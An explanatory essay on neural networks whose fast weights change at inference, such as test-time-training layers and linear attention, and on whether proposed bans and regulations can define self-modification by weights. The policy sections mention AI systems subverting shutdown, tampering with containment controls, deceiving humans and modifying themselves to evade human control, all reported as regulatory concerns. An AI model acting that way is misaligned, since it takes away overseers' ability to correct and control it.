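# AI models whose weights change while they run, and rules that define self-modification by weights

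## Weights, activations and models that keep changing

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these weights, and in most of the AI models that people use today, they then stay the same while the model answers questions. Some newer designs, including fast-weight models, networks with test-time-training layers and Google's Titans architecture, change some of their weights each time they process an input and usually discard the changes afterwards.

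Some proposals would ban AI systems that modify themselves. Such a ban needs a definition of modification, and "a change to the model's weights after release" seems like a natural one. Whether it works depends on what a weight is.

### One layer, one step of training

The basic building block of a neural network is a layer, which in its simplest form computes y = Wx. Here x is the input, a list of numbers, W is a grid of numbers (a matrix) and y is the output. Suppose x is (2, 1), the first row of W is (1, 0) and the second row is (0.5, 1). Each row produces one output number. The first gives 1×2 + 0×1 = 2 and the second gives 0.5×2 + 1×1 = 2, so y is (2, 2).

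The four numbers in W are weights, which are set during training and determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. A large model has billions of them. *What are Weights?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes a trained model as essentially one specific configuration of those values. The two numbers in y are activations, the temporary numbers a network computes from a particular input. In a real network, y passes through a simple nonlinear function and becomes the x of the next layer. This repeats through dozens of layers, and all the intermediate results count as activations. When the network receives a different input, it computes new activations to replace the old ones, using the same weights.

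Training is what changes W. Suppose the right answer for this x was (2, 3), so that the second output came out too low by 1. A loss function turns the error into a single number, say half the sum of the squared errors, which here is 0.5. Gradient descent then works out how the loss would respond to a small increase in each weight (the list of these responses is the gradient, written ∇ℓ) and moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

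W_new = W − η∇ℓ

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. For this layer, the gradient is the error multiplied by the input. The first row had no error, so it stays the same. For the second row, the gradient is −1 times (2, 1), or (−2, −1), and with η = 0.1 the row moves from (0.5, 1) to (0.7, 1.1). The same x now gives a second output of 2.5, and the loss has dropped from 0.5 to 0.125.

The change to W was computed directly from x, so W now carries a trace of that input. The trace also affects the outputs for unrelated inputs. Before the step, the input (0, 1) gave (0, 1), and now it gives (0, 1.1). A discarded activation has no such effect on the output for the next input.

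### What happens when a language model runs

Language models learn by repeating this kind of step an enormous number of times over a huge body of text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the loss measures how badly the model predicted the next token. In the other phase, inference, someone runs the trained network on new input to get output. The model's context is the tokens it can draw on at a given moment, including the user's prompt, any pasted documents and the reply so far. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) splits inference into a "prefill" stage, in which the model processes the tokens it has received, and a "decode" stage, in which it predicts what comes next.

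In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the tokens in the context influence one another through attention. Each attention layer multiplies a token's activations by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the newest token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, and the better a key matches, the more of its value the layer mixes into the result. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in what is called the KV cache and reuses them for each new token instead of recomputing them.

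The cache can get very big. Suppose a model has 32 attention layers and stores a key and a value of 4,096 numbers each per token per layer, at two bytes a number. Its cache takes up about half a megabyte per token, or about 52 gigabytes for a context of 100,000 tokens. Designers can reduce the memory used per token, but in a standard transformer the cache still grows linearly with the length of the context. Tandon and colleagues point out that the work of scanning the cache for every new token also grows linearly. Much of the research on models that update themselves while running began as an attempt to avoid this growth in memory and computation.

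Everything in the KV cache is an activation by the definitions above, because the network computed it from this particular input. It can still change the model's behavior considerably. If a user pastes a style guide into a conversation, later answers will follow it, even though no weights have changed. The "memory" features of commercial chatbots rely on the same effect. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), explains that ChatGPT recalls a user's name by looking up information in context, without changing its parameters.

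### Why most models stay frozen

When training ends, the developer saves the weights in a checkpoint, the stored file (or, for large models, often several files) that is released, tested or inspected. Developers also save checkpoints during training, and NTIA's *Glossary*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, lists pre-trained weights, weights from intermediate checkpoints and weights of fine-tuned models as different types. To run the model, a company loads one checkpoint into its servers' memory and keeps the weights frozen, meaning that nothing in the running system changes them.

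Language models are still normally trained and then frozen, as Downes (2026) noted in late November 2026 in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. He was commenting on a paper of the same title, in which Jiajun Fan and colleagues built an exception, a language model that adjusts its own weights. They tested it by having a deliberately broken version repair itself. A year earlier, Wilf-Townsend (2025) wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model able to update itself through everyday use.

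Providers do replace frozen models. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), they update deployed models centrally, in cycles of weeks to months, rather than after each user interaction. Wilf-Townsend mentions a faster case, the coding company Cursor, which updates its Tab model several times a day. Even there, it is the company that makes each new version and replaces the old one.

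Companies have several reasons for keeping a deployed model's weights fixed. One is cost, because a single copy of the weights can serve a whole batch of users at once, and most of that saving disappears if every user needs a different copy. Others concern trust. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists questions a team would have to answer before letting a deployed model alter itself routinely: whether someone could poison it with bad data, whether it would forget what it had learned, and whether the team could test each change for regressions, audit it and roll it back. The Oxford AIGI essay adds that a model's training to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else, with nothing protecting it, so a model that kept learning from its users might gradually overwrite it.

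### Networks that update while they run

Nothing in the mathematics requires the weights to stay frozen. The next token of a text is a ready-made right answer for whatever the model predicted, so the running system can compute a loss on the text in front of it and take a gradient step. Tandon and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly network, a transformer with all its attention layers taken out. Such a network has no memory: it predicts each token from the one before it and nothing else. They then let it take one step of gradient descent at every token,

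W_t = W_(t−1) − η∇ℓ_t(W_(t−1))

where ℓ_t is the loss on token t. It is the update from the one-layer example, now running during inference. After two tokens the weights hold a trace of the first, and the network can use that trace in predicting the third. The weights have taken over the job that the KV cache does in an ordinary transformer.

Most designs of this kind update only some of their parameters, so their weights can be divided into slow and fast. Slow weights are set in training and stay fixed while the model processes an input. Fast weights are numbers that the network uses as weights but rewrites as it reads each input. *TTT in VLA Models* (2026) adds a test-time-training layer to an existing robot-control network (VLA stands for vision-language-action). All the parameters of the original network are slow weights. The added layer also has slow weights, including the matrices that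 produce its queries, keys and values. Its fast weights are the parameters of a small two-layer network inside it, which change as the robot operates.

Two learning processes then run, one inside the other. The inner loop updates the fast weights on one input, while the outer loop is ordinary training, which sets the slow weights. The two loops have different objectives. *Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds on a design in which the inner loop makes the fast weights better at returning a value when given its key, which is a kind of memorising. The outer loop measures performance on the task after those inner updates and adjusts the slow weights so that what the inner loop memorises is useful later. Once the model is in use, the outer loop stops but the inner loop continues, so gradient descent is no longer a fairly reliable sign that such a model is in training.

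Whether the changes persist is a separate design choice. A reset returns changed parameters to their starting values, for example when an input or session ends. Cai and colleagues reset the fast weights between sequences to starting values that the outer loop has learned. These starting values are stored in the checkpoint with the rest of the trained model. The values that the fast weights take on partway through a document exist only in the machine's working memory, and after the reset the model's weights are identical to those the developer released.

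Without a reset, the effects of one input can carry over to the next. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) treats persistence as the key distinction for learning after deployment. Where the information persists seems to matter little in the paper's account, which counts "writable states or parameter updates" alike. A definition based on weights would have to distinguish between the two.

### Why rules point at the weights

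Rules about weights are easier to write and enforce than rules about activations because weights are stored in a file. An inspector can copy the file, test it and approve it. The inspector can also compute the file's hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes if even one bit of the file does, and use it later to check whether a company is still running the approved model. Activations can't be checked this way because they differ for every input and mostly disappear within a fraction of a second.

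Much of existing AI oversight depends on a model's weights staying the same after it is tested. The Oxford AIGI essay describes a government institute that receives a model, evaluates it and writes a report, after which the developer deploys the model. The report is informative to the public only because the deployed model is the one the institute tested. Wilf-Townsend observes that some approaches to AI regulation likewise treat the model as a finished product. Legislators have also begun to mention weights in statutes. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer.

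Companies that depend on a model also come to rely on its exact file. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is that it loses its certification, more than the computing time required. Benchmark reports, red-team reviews (attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour) and outside sign-offs all refer to the exact bits of a released checkpoint. Any ordinary update produces a different checkpoint, which has to be tested and approved again.

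Liu and colleagues get around this by using the rounding that developers often apply before release, which saves space by storing each weight as one of sixteen levels. They change the running model's weights, but never by enough for a weight to round to a different level, so rounding the changed weights reproduces the released file. In a model with 27 billion parameters, they constrained roughly 24 billion weights in this way, and all of them rounded back to their original levels. Yet the running model had learned new facts. The researchers say that it computes a different function from the released model, and they do not claim that the old test results carry over to it. A matching hash would confirm that the released file was unchanged, but would not show what the model had learned since.

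So far, changing a model's weights has nearly always been a separate, deliberate act. A company decides to train a new version, and a regulator could step in before its release. A rule-maker who assumes updates work this way might write, "No AI system's weights may change after release, except through an approved update." This section calls that the sample rule. It is easy to apply to an ordinary language model, because an inspector can compare the weights in the server's memory with the approved file and treat any difference as a violation.

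On a network with fast weights, the same comparison may fail before the model has finished the first document a user gives it, then succeed again after the reset. Running such a model changes some of its weights, so it is unclear what a ban on changing weights prohibits. If "weights" means the numbers in the released file, the developer has broken no rule, but neither has a developer whose system never resets and keeps learning in memory for a year. If it means whatever numbers are acting as weights at the moment, the rule forbids the model to run unless a regulator approves an update every few thousand tokens. Someone could also reasonably object that fast weights are activations, since they are temporary numbers computed from one input.

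## What bans and existing rules say about changing a model

The sample rule states a common idea, that an AI system should not rewrite itself, in terms of weights. Only a few actual bans mention weights. Some restrict what a system can do, and some limit the computing used to train it. This difference matters for fast-weight models because only a rule that depends on weights has to separate them from activations.

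A lawyer applying any of these texts to such a model would need to know what has to stay the same, what counts as a change, and whether that includes a change that disappears after a few minutes. Hardly any of the drafters addressed temporary changes, so the lawyer would mostly have to infer their status from general wording.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the broadest American proposal on 23 September 2026. The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules in place. Congress has not passed it, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

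The two main thresholds in the Sanders superintelligence bill don't depend on whether a model's weights change. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill text defines superintelligence in two ways, as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks and as one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The pause covers systems whose training took 10^25 or more operations (individual additions and multiplications). A small model that retrained itself every night could therefore miss both thresholds, even though a model whose weights never change could meet them. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar that predates the published text, also counted any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level capabilities. Modification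 there means a change that a person might make to the system later.

The bill covers self-modification through a list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Del Schlangen, who examined the bill for the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, says a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of the six. Press coverage identifies five of them. Schlangen lists the first, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another, hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds three more: giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. The sponsors had also promised, in Office of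 Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, to ban systems with abilities "like subverting shutdown commands".

Accounts differ on whether the trait about modifying functions would be banned or treated as a warning sign, but a ban is better supported. Stan, working from the official section-by-section summary, describes the trait as a warning sign to watch for. Schlangen describes a flat prohibition, and Roll Call reports that Casar also presented the list to journalists as a ban.

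Under Roll Call's description, a system would have the trait once it could modify its functions, whether or not it ever did so. Comparing weights before and after use would therefore be a poor test. An agent with frozen weights might still have the trait if it could write and run a training script, and the comparison would not show this.

The word "functions" is harder to apply. In the mathematical sense, any effective gradient step changes a network's function, and a model with a test-time-training layer takes such steps continuously as it runs. In ordinary English, a system's functions are the jobs it does. A memory that helps a model recall page 3 of a contract while it reads page 90 doesn't change those jobs, but an agent that writes itself a new tool for moving money has arguably added one, even if its weights are frozen. A court would probably prefer the ordinary sense, because the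 mathematical one would criminalize a spam filter that learns from its user's corrections.

Schlangen also notes that the bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) only once and doesn't define it. Schlangen's article describes RSI as AI that "iteratively designs and builds better AI". The missing definition is awkward for Casar, who posted "Ban RSI" in early November and pointed to this bill when an interviewer asked how such a ban would work.

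The article's larger complaint is that the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies already have. In their press release, the sponsors say today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", and the bill lists both abilities as precursors. Schlangen also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. Schlangen grants that it is debatable whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research, but notes that the bill doesn't qualify "automate" with an adverb.

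A press release does not settle what a statute means, and a judge could read automating "the process" of AI research as doing all of it, a much stricter test than helping with parts. The complaint still has force because the trait, as worded, sets no minimum amount of automation. The bill's criminal penalties, up to 20 years in prison, cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness generally means going ahead despite a known risk. A developer who knew that a fast-weight layer might count as a system modifying its own functions, and released it anyway, could not be sure of avoiding prosecution.

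In an interview released on 11 November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against RSI alone would be an important priority for the next Congress and might attract Republican support. Its drafters will have to define RSI, and a definition by weights would be an easy choice.

### Two other bills in Congress

Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act is closer in structure to the sample rule because it combines a ban with a way to get permission. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), it would ban models that recursively self-improve, and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. Stan relies on a summary Khanna gave to CNBC, and Khanna had not introduced the bill as of 29 September 2026.

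The list of protected things does not include weights. Containment and shutdown controls, such as a sandbox that blocks network access or a switch that cuts power to the servers, are usually in the software and hardware around the model. A model could tamper with these controls without changing any of its weights, and a test-time-training layer can keep rewriting its fast weights without affecting the controls. "Core objectives" are more of a problem, because engineers cannot identify which numbers in a checkpoint store a model's objectives. In a typical test-time-training layer, the loss that the inner loop minimises stays fixed while the fast weights change, so a developer could argue that the objective had not changed. A regulator might reply that the relevant objective is the one the whole model pursues.

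The word "recursively" would also affect what a ban covers. Each inner-loop step starts from the weights that the previous step left, so the process does repeat, but in most designs the update rule stays the same from token to token. The network accumulates information about a document without getting better at improving itself. Most people who worry about recursive self-improvement (RSI) have in mind systems that do get better at improving themselves.

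An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), would set up a federal testing programme for models above 10^26 operations. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025, and Congress has not enacted it. As LegisLetter's *S. 2938* summarises it, the programme would assess systems moving toward superintelligence, which it describes as able to work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to get around human control. Changing parameters would not be enough to meet that description, because the change would have to help the system escape control. The bill does not ban self-modification itself. The text on Congress.wiki requires, within 360 days of enactment, a recommendation to Congress for permanent oversight, drawing on test findings about risks such as self-replication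 and scheming.

### Proposals from scientists and campaigners

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on a set of red lines. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. One red line is that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The statement has no legal force.

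The statement prohibits a system from improving itself without human approval, so a change that made the system worse would be allowed. This does little to exclude fast weights, because the inner loop's updates are meant to improve the network's later predictions. Whether those updates happen without human approval depends on what the human approves. The engineers who built the layer approved the mechanism, but nobody approves the individual updates. The scientists were plainly thinking of a system that makes itself more capable in general, and the statement also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability. But it sets no minimum size or duration for an improvement to count.

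*A Narrow Path*, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in October 2024, would regulate conduct. One of its conditions for safety is that there be no AIs improving AIs, because such improvement could become too fast for people to oversee. The condition applies most naturally to a laboratory that uses one model to develop the next. It fits a network adjusting its own memory poorly, although a literal reading could cover that too.

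Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the nonprofits Khanna consulted, took a third approach in an international agreement they drafted in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the number of operations in a training run and track AI chips to check compliance. The agreement would also outlaw research that advances toward superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify. No government has adopted it. The cap depends on distinguishing training from use. This differs from the distinction between weights and activations, but fast weights blur both. The researchers acknowledge that new development methods could weaken the agreement. Learning during inference seems to be one such method.

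Gordon Worley's *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* comes closest to the underlying worry, using a distinction from control theory. A closed-loop system's outputs affect its later inputs, while an open-loop system's do not. Worley gives the example of a paperclip-making machine that is falling short of its target. A person has to improve the machine if it is open-loop, and can exercise judgement in doing so, but a closed-loop machine may be able to observe the shortfall and adjust itself. Worley would therefore restrict AI that can modify its behaviour without a training process that has a human in the loop, and guesses that a moratorium on such systems would make people perhaps 20% safer.

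This rule would restrict changes in behaviour, whatever produces them. Worley admits that this creates a difficulty, because a language model can use memory or context to change its behaviour without changing its weights. It therefore looks open-loop at one level of description and closed-loop at another. An ordinary transformer following a style guide that a user pasted in might be covered. When a commenter presses Worley about models with no memory and a short context, Worley replies that some systems are more closed than others, and that one has to look at how the particular AI works. Having to do so makes the proposal considerably less simple.

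Another commenter suggests a narrower definition, in which a model that only reads its own earlier output is autoregressive, and the loop closes only when the system also receives an evaluation of how well it did. An AI would then need some objective function at inference time to change its behaviour without human training. Test-time training has one in the loss of its inner loop, but an ordinary transformer has none while it runs. With this amendment, the rule could distinguish a KV cache from a test-time-training layer without mentioning weights. The definition doesn't fit test-time training perfectly, because the inner loop usually scores prediction or recall, and the commenter seems to mean success at some goal.

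According to the comments, such a rule would also affect many systems already in use. Factories have used closed-loop controllers with neural networks since the mid-1990s, and self-driving cars, drones and advanced heating systems work on similar principles. Engineers already limit how far and how fast these controllers may adapt, and a general moratorium would need exceptions for nearly all of them.

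### Two texts that do mention weights

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, defined a model weight as a "numerical parameter within an AI model" that helps determine the model's outputs for a given input. The order required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government who held the weights and how the companies protected them. Nothing in the order stopped a company from changing its model's weights, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

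The definition does not depend on when a number gets its value or how long it keeps it. Fast weights halfway through a document seem to fit, because they are numbers inside the model that help determine its output. The keys and values in a KV cache also help determine the output. The order did not need to specify whether they are parameters "within" the model, because a thief who wants to copy a model needs the checkpoint and has little use for the cache. A definition can be adequate for protecting a file but too loose for a rule that makes every change a violation.

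California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has a similar division. Its security provision covers unreleased weights, while its provision on later changes requires a large developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law also counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. Neither the reporting rule nor the threshold uses a difference in the weights to determine whether a developer needs a new report.

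### The EU's rules for systems that continue to learn

The European Union's AI Act is more explicit than any of the American texts about systems that change in use. Its definition of an AI system covers one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and a recital in the explanatory preamble describes adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets the system change while in use. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a frozen model is an AI system too, and adaptiveness breaks no rule by itself. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition add that an adapted system may give different results for the same inputs.

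The restrictions apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must check that it meets the Act's requirements, a process called a conformity assessment. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. This is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose. A planned change to a few billion weights is therefore not a substantial modification, but a one-line change to the system's instructions could be if it gave the system a new purpose.

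For high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release, the Act does not count changes to the system and its performance as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the time of the assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. A separate article requires providers of these systems to deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

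Suppose a company sells an applicant-screening system with a test-time-training layer in it. The Act does not mention such layers, but the company could document which parameters the inner loop changes, by what rule, between which limits, and when they reset. It could then argue that it had determined every update in advance. Describing the changes in performance would be harder, because the fast weights depend on the application the system is reading. Resetting them after each applicant would help to show that one person's file cannot affect the next person's score, but the Act does not require a reset. For systems of this type, the provider also carries out the assessment itself, so no official would have approved the plan beforehand, and the sample rule's "approved update" is stricter in this respect.

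Large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, fall under a separate chapter, and there the Commission uses computing power. Under guidelines it published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one, with a provider's duties for the modification, if

C_mod > C_orig / 3

where C_mod is the training compute used for the modification and C_orig is the training compute of the original. If the original took 3 × 10^24 operations, a company could spend up to 10^24 on changing it without taking on those duties. When the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute a third of a fixed threshold: 10^25 operations for models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk, and 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The number of altered weights and the length of time they stay altered make no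 difference. A company that erased a model's safety training with a cheap round of fine-tuning would remain far below the line, and it is unclear whether the arithmetic of an inner loop would count toward it at all.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them. Under the proposal, they would apply by December 2027 at the latest for most uses and by August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. The guidelines set out the Commission's interpretation and do not bind the courts.

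### Locked algorithms in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced the same problem earlier, because it has to approve medical software that might later learn from patients. In an April 2019 discussion paper, it defined a "locked" algorithm as one that always gives the same output for a given input and stays the same however often people use it. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same input may produce a different output after an update.

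An inspector can apply this definition without looking inside the model. For a network with fast weights, the answer depends on what counts as the input. If the network resets after every patient record and the input is the complete record, the same record produces the same output each time, leaving aside any deliberate randomness, because the network starts from the same values. If the input is a single sentence in the middle of the record, the output may vary with what came before, as it may in an ordinary transformer, which has no fast weights. Without a reset, even the same complete record may get a different output next time, because the network has changed with use. How long the changes last therefore matters under this definition, although the FDA never mentioned it.

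The paper was a proposal for discussion, and the FDA has since developed a way to permit planned changes. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. For example, a company whose software reads chest scans might get advance permission to retrain it on images from new scanners, if the retrained version passes the tests in the plan. Congress wrote these plans into law at the end of 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on their use for AI devices in December 2024. In that guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to state whether software will make the changes automatically and whether the changes will differ between devices.

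The plans therefore allow a device to learn, as long as the FDA has reviewed the method of learning in advance. Neither the plans nor the EU's exception for pre-determined changes requires a frozen checkpoint, but only the plans need a regulator's agreement.

### A rule made for testing

None of the bans described here defines self-modification as a change to the weights, and most do not depend on a clean line between weights and activations. They are hard to apply to fast weights mainly because words such as "functions", "improve" and "training" have no agreed lower limit.

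| Text | What it restricts or regulates | What counts as a change | Does duration matter? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar bill, S. 5493 | Capability; training compute for the pause | Capacity to modify its own functions | None stated in the reported wording | Introduced September 2026, not law |
| Khanna's planned bill | Conduct of the model | Recursive self-improvement; changing its own objectives, containment or shutdown controls | None stated in the reported summary | Not yet introduced in late September 2026 |
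| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938 | Testing of models above 10^26 operations | Self-modification that gets around human control | None stated in the reported summary | Introduced September 2025, not law |
| Beijing red lines | Capability | Self-improvement without human approval and assistance | None stated | Voluntary statement, March 2024 |
| *A Narrow Path* | Conduct | AIs improving AIs | Speed is the main concern | Proposal, October 2024 |
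| Draft international agreement | Training compute; some research | Training above a cap | No, it counts operations | Draft, November 2025 |
| Worley's proposal | Behaviour | Behaviour that changes without human-supervised training | Temporary changes may count | Proposal |
| Executive Order 14110 | Weights, for reporting and security | No ban on changes | Does not arise | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Weights, for security; modified models, for reporting | Substantial modification | None stated | In effect since January 2026 |
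| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Compliance and intended purpose | Unplanned change that affects either one | None stated | In force; Commission proposed delaying these duties |
| Commission guidelines, general-purpose models | Compute used to modify a model | More than a third of the original training compute | No, it counts operations | Published July 2025, not binding on courts |
| FDA, locked algorithms and change plans | Output for a given input; changes to an authorised device | A different result for the same input; a change outside the plan | Yes, by implication | 2019 definition was a proposal; change plans in use |

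The sample rule forbids any change to a released system's weights without an approved update. It is simplified for analysis and doesn't come from any law or bill, but its parts resemble existing texts. Executive Order 14110 referred to weights, and both Khanna's plan and the FDA's procedure make an exception for changes that an agency approves. For ordinary models, the rule is also far easier to check than most of the texts in the table. Testing whether a system has the capacity to modify its own functions could take months, and experts might still disagree about the result. A drafter trying to make "Ban RSI" enforceable could easily write a similar rule.

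But the rule sets no minimum size or duration for a change. Taken literally, it prohibits an unapproved change of one part in a million that lasts a tenth of a second.

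## Fast weights and linear attention

Some widely used language models already make small, short-lived changes to their weights at every token. In about three quarters of their attention layers, a fixed-size matrix replaces the growing KV cache. The layer multiplies its input by this matrix, as it would with any weight matrix, and updates the matrix with each token. Research on such fast weights goes back to the 1980s.

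### From synapses to transformers

The idea of fast weights began in models of the brain. In 1981 Christoph von der Malsburg proposed that the effective strength of a connection between two neurons is the product of a conventional slow weight and a fast one that depends on the context. Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut instead added the two weights together in a 1987 study of retraining networks whose slow and fast weights learn at different rates. *Memory and attention in deep learning* (2021) defines fast weights as weights that change more slowly than the activity of neurons but much faster than ordinary weights.

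According to *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021), no network before 1991 had learned by gradient descent to compute quick changes to fast weights. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of that paper, built one in work published in 1991 and 1992, so this is partly a claim about his own priority. In these systems, a slow network reads the input and at each step produces instructions for changing the weights of a second, fast network. Training adjusts only the slow network, which in effect learns to program the fast one.

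A fast network with 128 inputs and 128 outputs has 16,384 weights. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) points out that this is generally too many for another network to produce one by one. Schmidhuber solved this problem with the outer product. The slow network produces just two lists of 128 numbers, a and b, and the system adds a_i × b_j to the weight in row i and column j, so 256 numbers can change all 16,384 weights.

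Ba and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, gave a matrix of this sort to a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of activations h forward. Their update was

A_t = λA_(t−1) + η h_t h_t^T

where h_t h_t^T is the outer product of h_t with itself, η sets the strength of each new entry, and a λ slightly below 1 makes old entries fade. Before each step, the network passed its next h through A several times, which pulled it towards recent states that resembled it. Ba and colleagues had also noticed that this resembles attention. Schlag and colleagues made the connection exact for a family of transformers that other researchers had designed to save memory.

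### Attention as a weight matrix

Once an ordinary attention layer has compared the query q with the stored keys, a function called the softmax turns the resulting scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and the layer mixes the values in those proportions. Without the softmax, the output after t tokens is

y_t = v_1(k_1·q_t) + v_2(k_2·q_t) + … + v_t(k_t·q_t)

where k·q, the dot product, multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Each term v(k·q) equals (v k^T)q, in which v k^T is again an outer product, a grid with v_i × k_j in row i and column j. The query appears at the end of every term, so it can move outside the sum:

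y_t = (v_1 k_1^T + v_2 k_2^T + … + v_t k_t^T) q_t = W_t q_t

W_t = W_(t−1) + v_t k_t^T, starting from W_0 = 0

This is linear attention in its most basic form. The first line is the simplest neural-network layer, y = Wx, with the query as its input, and the second is Schmidhuber's outer-product instruction. The softmax in an ordinary transformer prevents this rearrangement because it makes each share depend on all the scores.

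Most practical versions replace the softmax instead of deleting it. They pass keys and queries through a function that makes every entry positive, then divide the output by a running total so that the shares still add up to 1. Schlag and colleagues showed that the core of such a layer is the same sum of outer products.

The two ways of writing y_t always give the same output. Software that follows the first keeps a list of keys and values, like a KV cache, while software that follows the second keeps only W. Engineers often combine them. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (Zhang, Ta and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that compares queries and keys directly within a chunk of text and passes only W on to the next chunk. How often W changes, and whether it exists at a given moment, therefore depends partly on how engineers schedule the arithmetic.

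The matrix uses much less memory than a cache on long inputs. For an attention head where each key and each value has 128 numbers, a cache stores 256 numbers per token. The matrix always has 16,384 numbers, as many as the cache holds after 64 tokens. After a million tokens, the cache is more than 15,000 times as large as the matrix.

### Adding and correcting

A fixed-size matrix eventually runs out of room for new values. If W starts at zero and a token writes the value (2, 1) under the key (1, 0), W becomes their outer product, with rows (2, 0) and (1, 0). The query (1, 0) then correctly returns (2, 1).

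Now suppose a later token writes the value (0, 3) under the same key, perhaps because the text corrects an earlier statement. Simple addition changes the rows of W to (2, 0) and (4, 0), so the same query returns (2, 4), which is the sum of the old and new values and matches neither. An ordinary attention layer with both pairs in its cache would weight them equally and return their average, (1, 2).

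Keys also interfere when they only partly overlap. If W holds only the value (0, 3) under the key (1, 0), the query (0.6, 0.8) returns (0, 1.8), even though nothing was stored under (0.6, 0.8). Keys avoid this interference completely only if they are all at right angles to one another, and at most d keys of d numbers each can meet that condition. Schlag and colleagues conclude that storing more than d associations will cause retrieval errors. A layer whose keys have 128 numbers can exceed this limit within a paragraph of text.

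Their remedy was the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published in 1960. Before writing, the layer looks up what W currently returns for the key, and then it writes only the difference:

W_t = W_(t−1) + β_t (v_t − W_(t−1) k_t) k_t^T

In the example, W returns (2, 1) for the key (1, 0), and the new value is (0, 3), so the difference is (−2, 2). With β = 1, the layer adds a grid with rows (−2, 0) and (2, 0). This leaves W with rows (0, 0) and (3, 0), so the query now returns the new value, (0, 3), instead of the old one. With β = 0.5 for the second write, the query would return (1, 2), halfway between the old and new values.

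### The same step as training

The delta rule also has a description that does not involve memory. Treat W as a very small model that should output v when its input is k, and measure its error with the usual loss, half the sum of the squared errors:

ℓ(W) = ½‖Wk − v‖²

The gradient is (Wk − v)k^T, so one step of gradient descent gives

W_new = W − η(Wk − v)k^T = W + η(v − Wk)k^T

which is the delta rule, with η in place of β. In the example, the loss just before the second write is ½(2² + 2²) = 4, and the write brings it down to 0.

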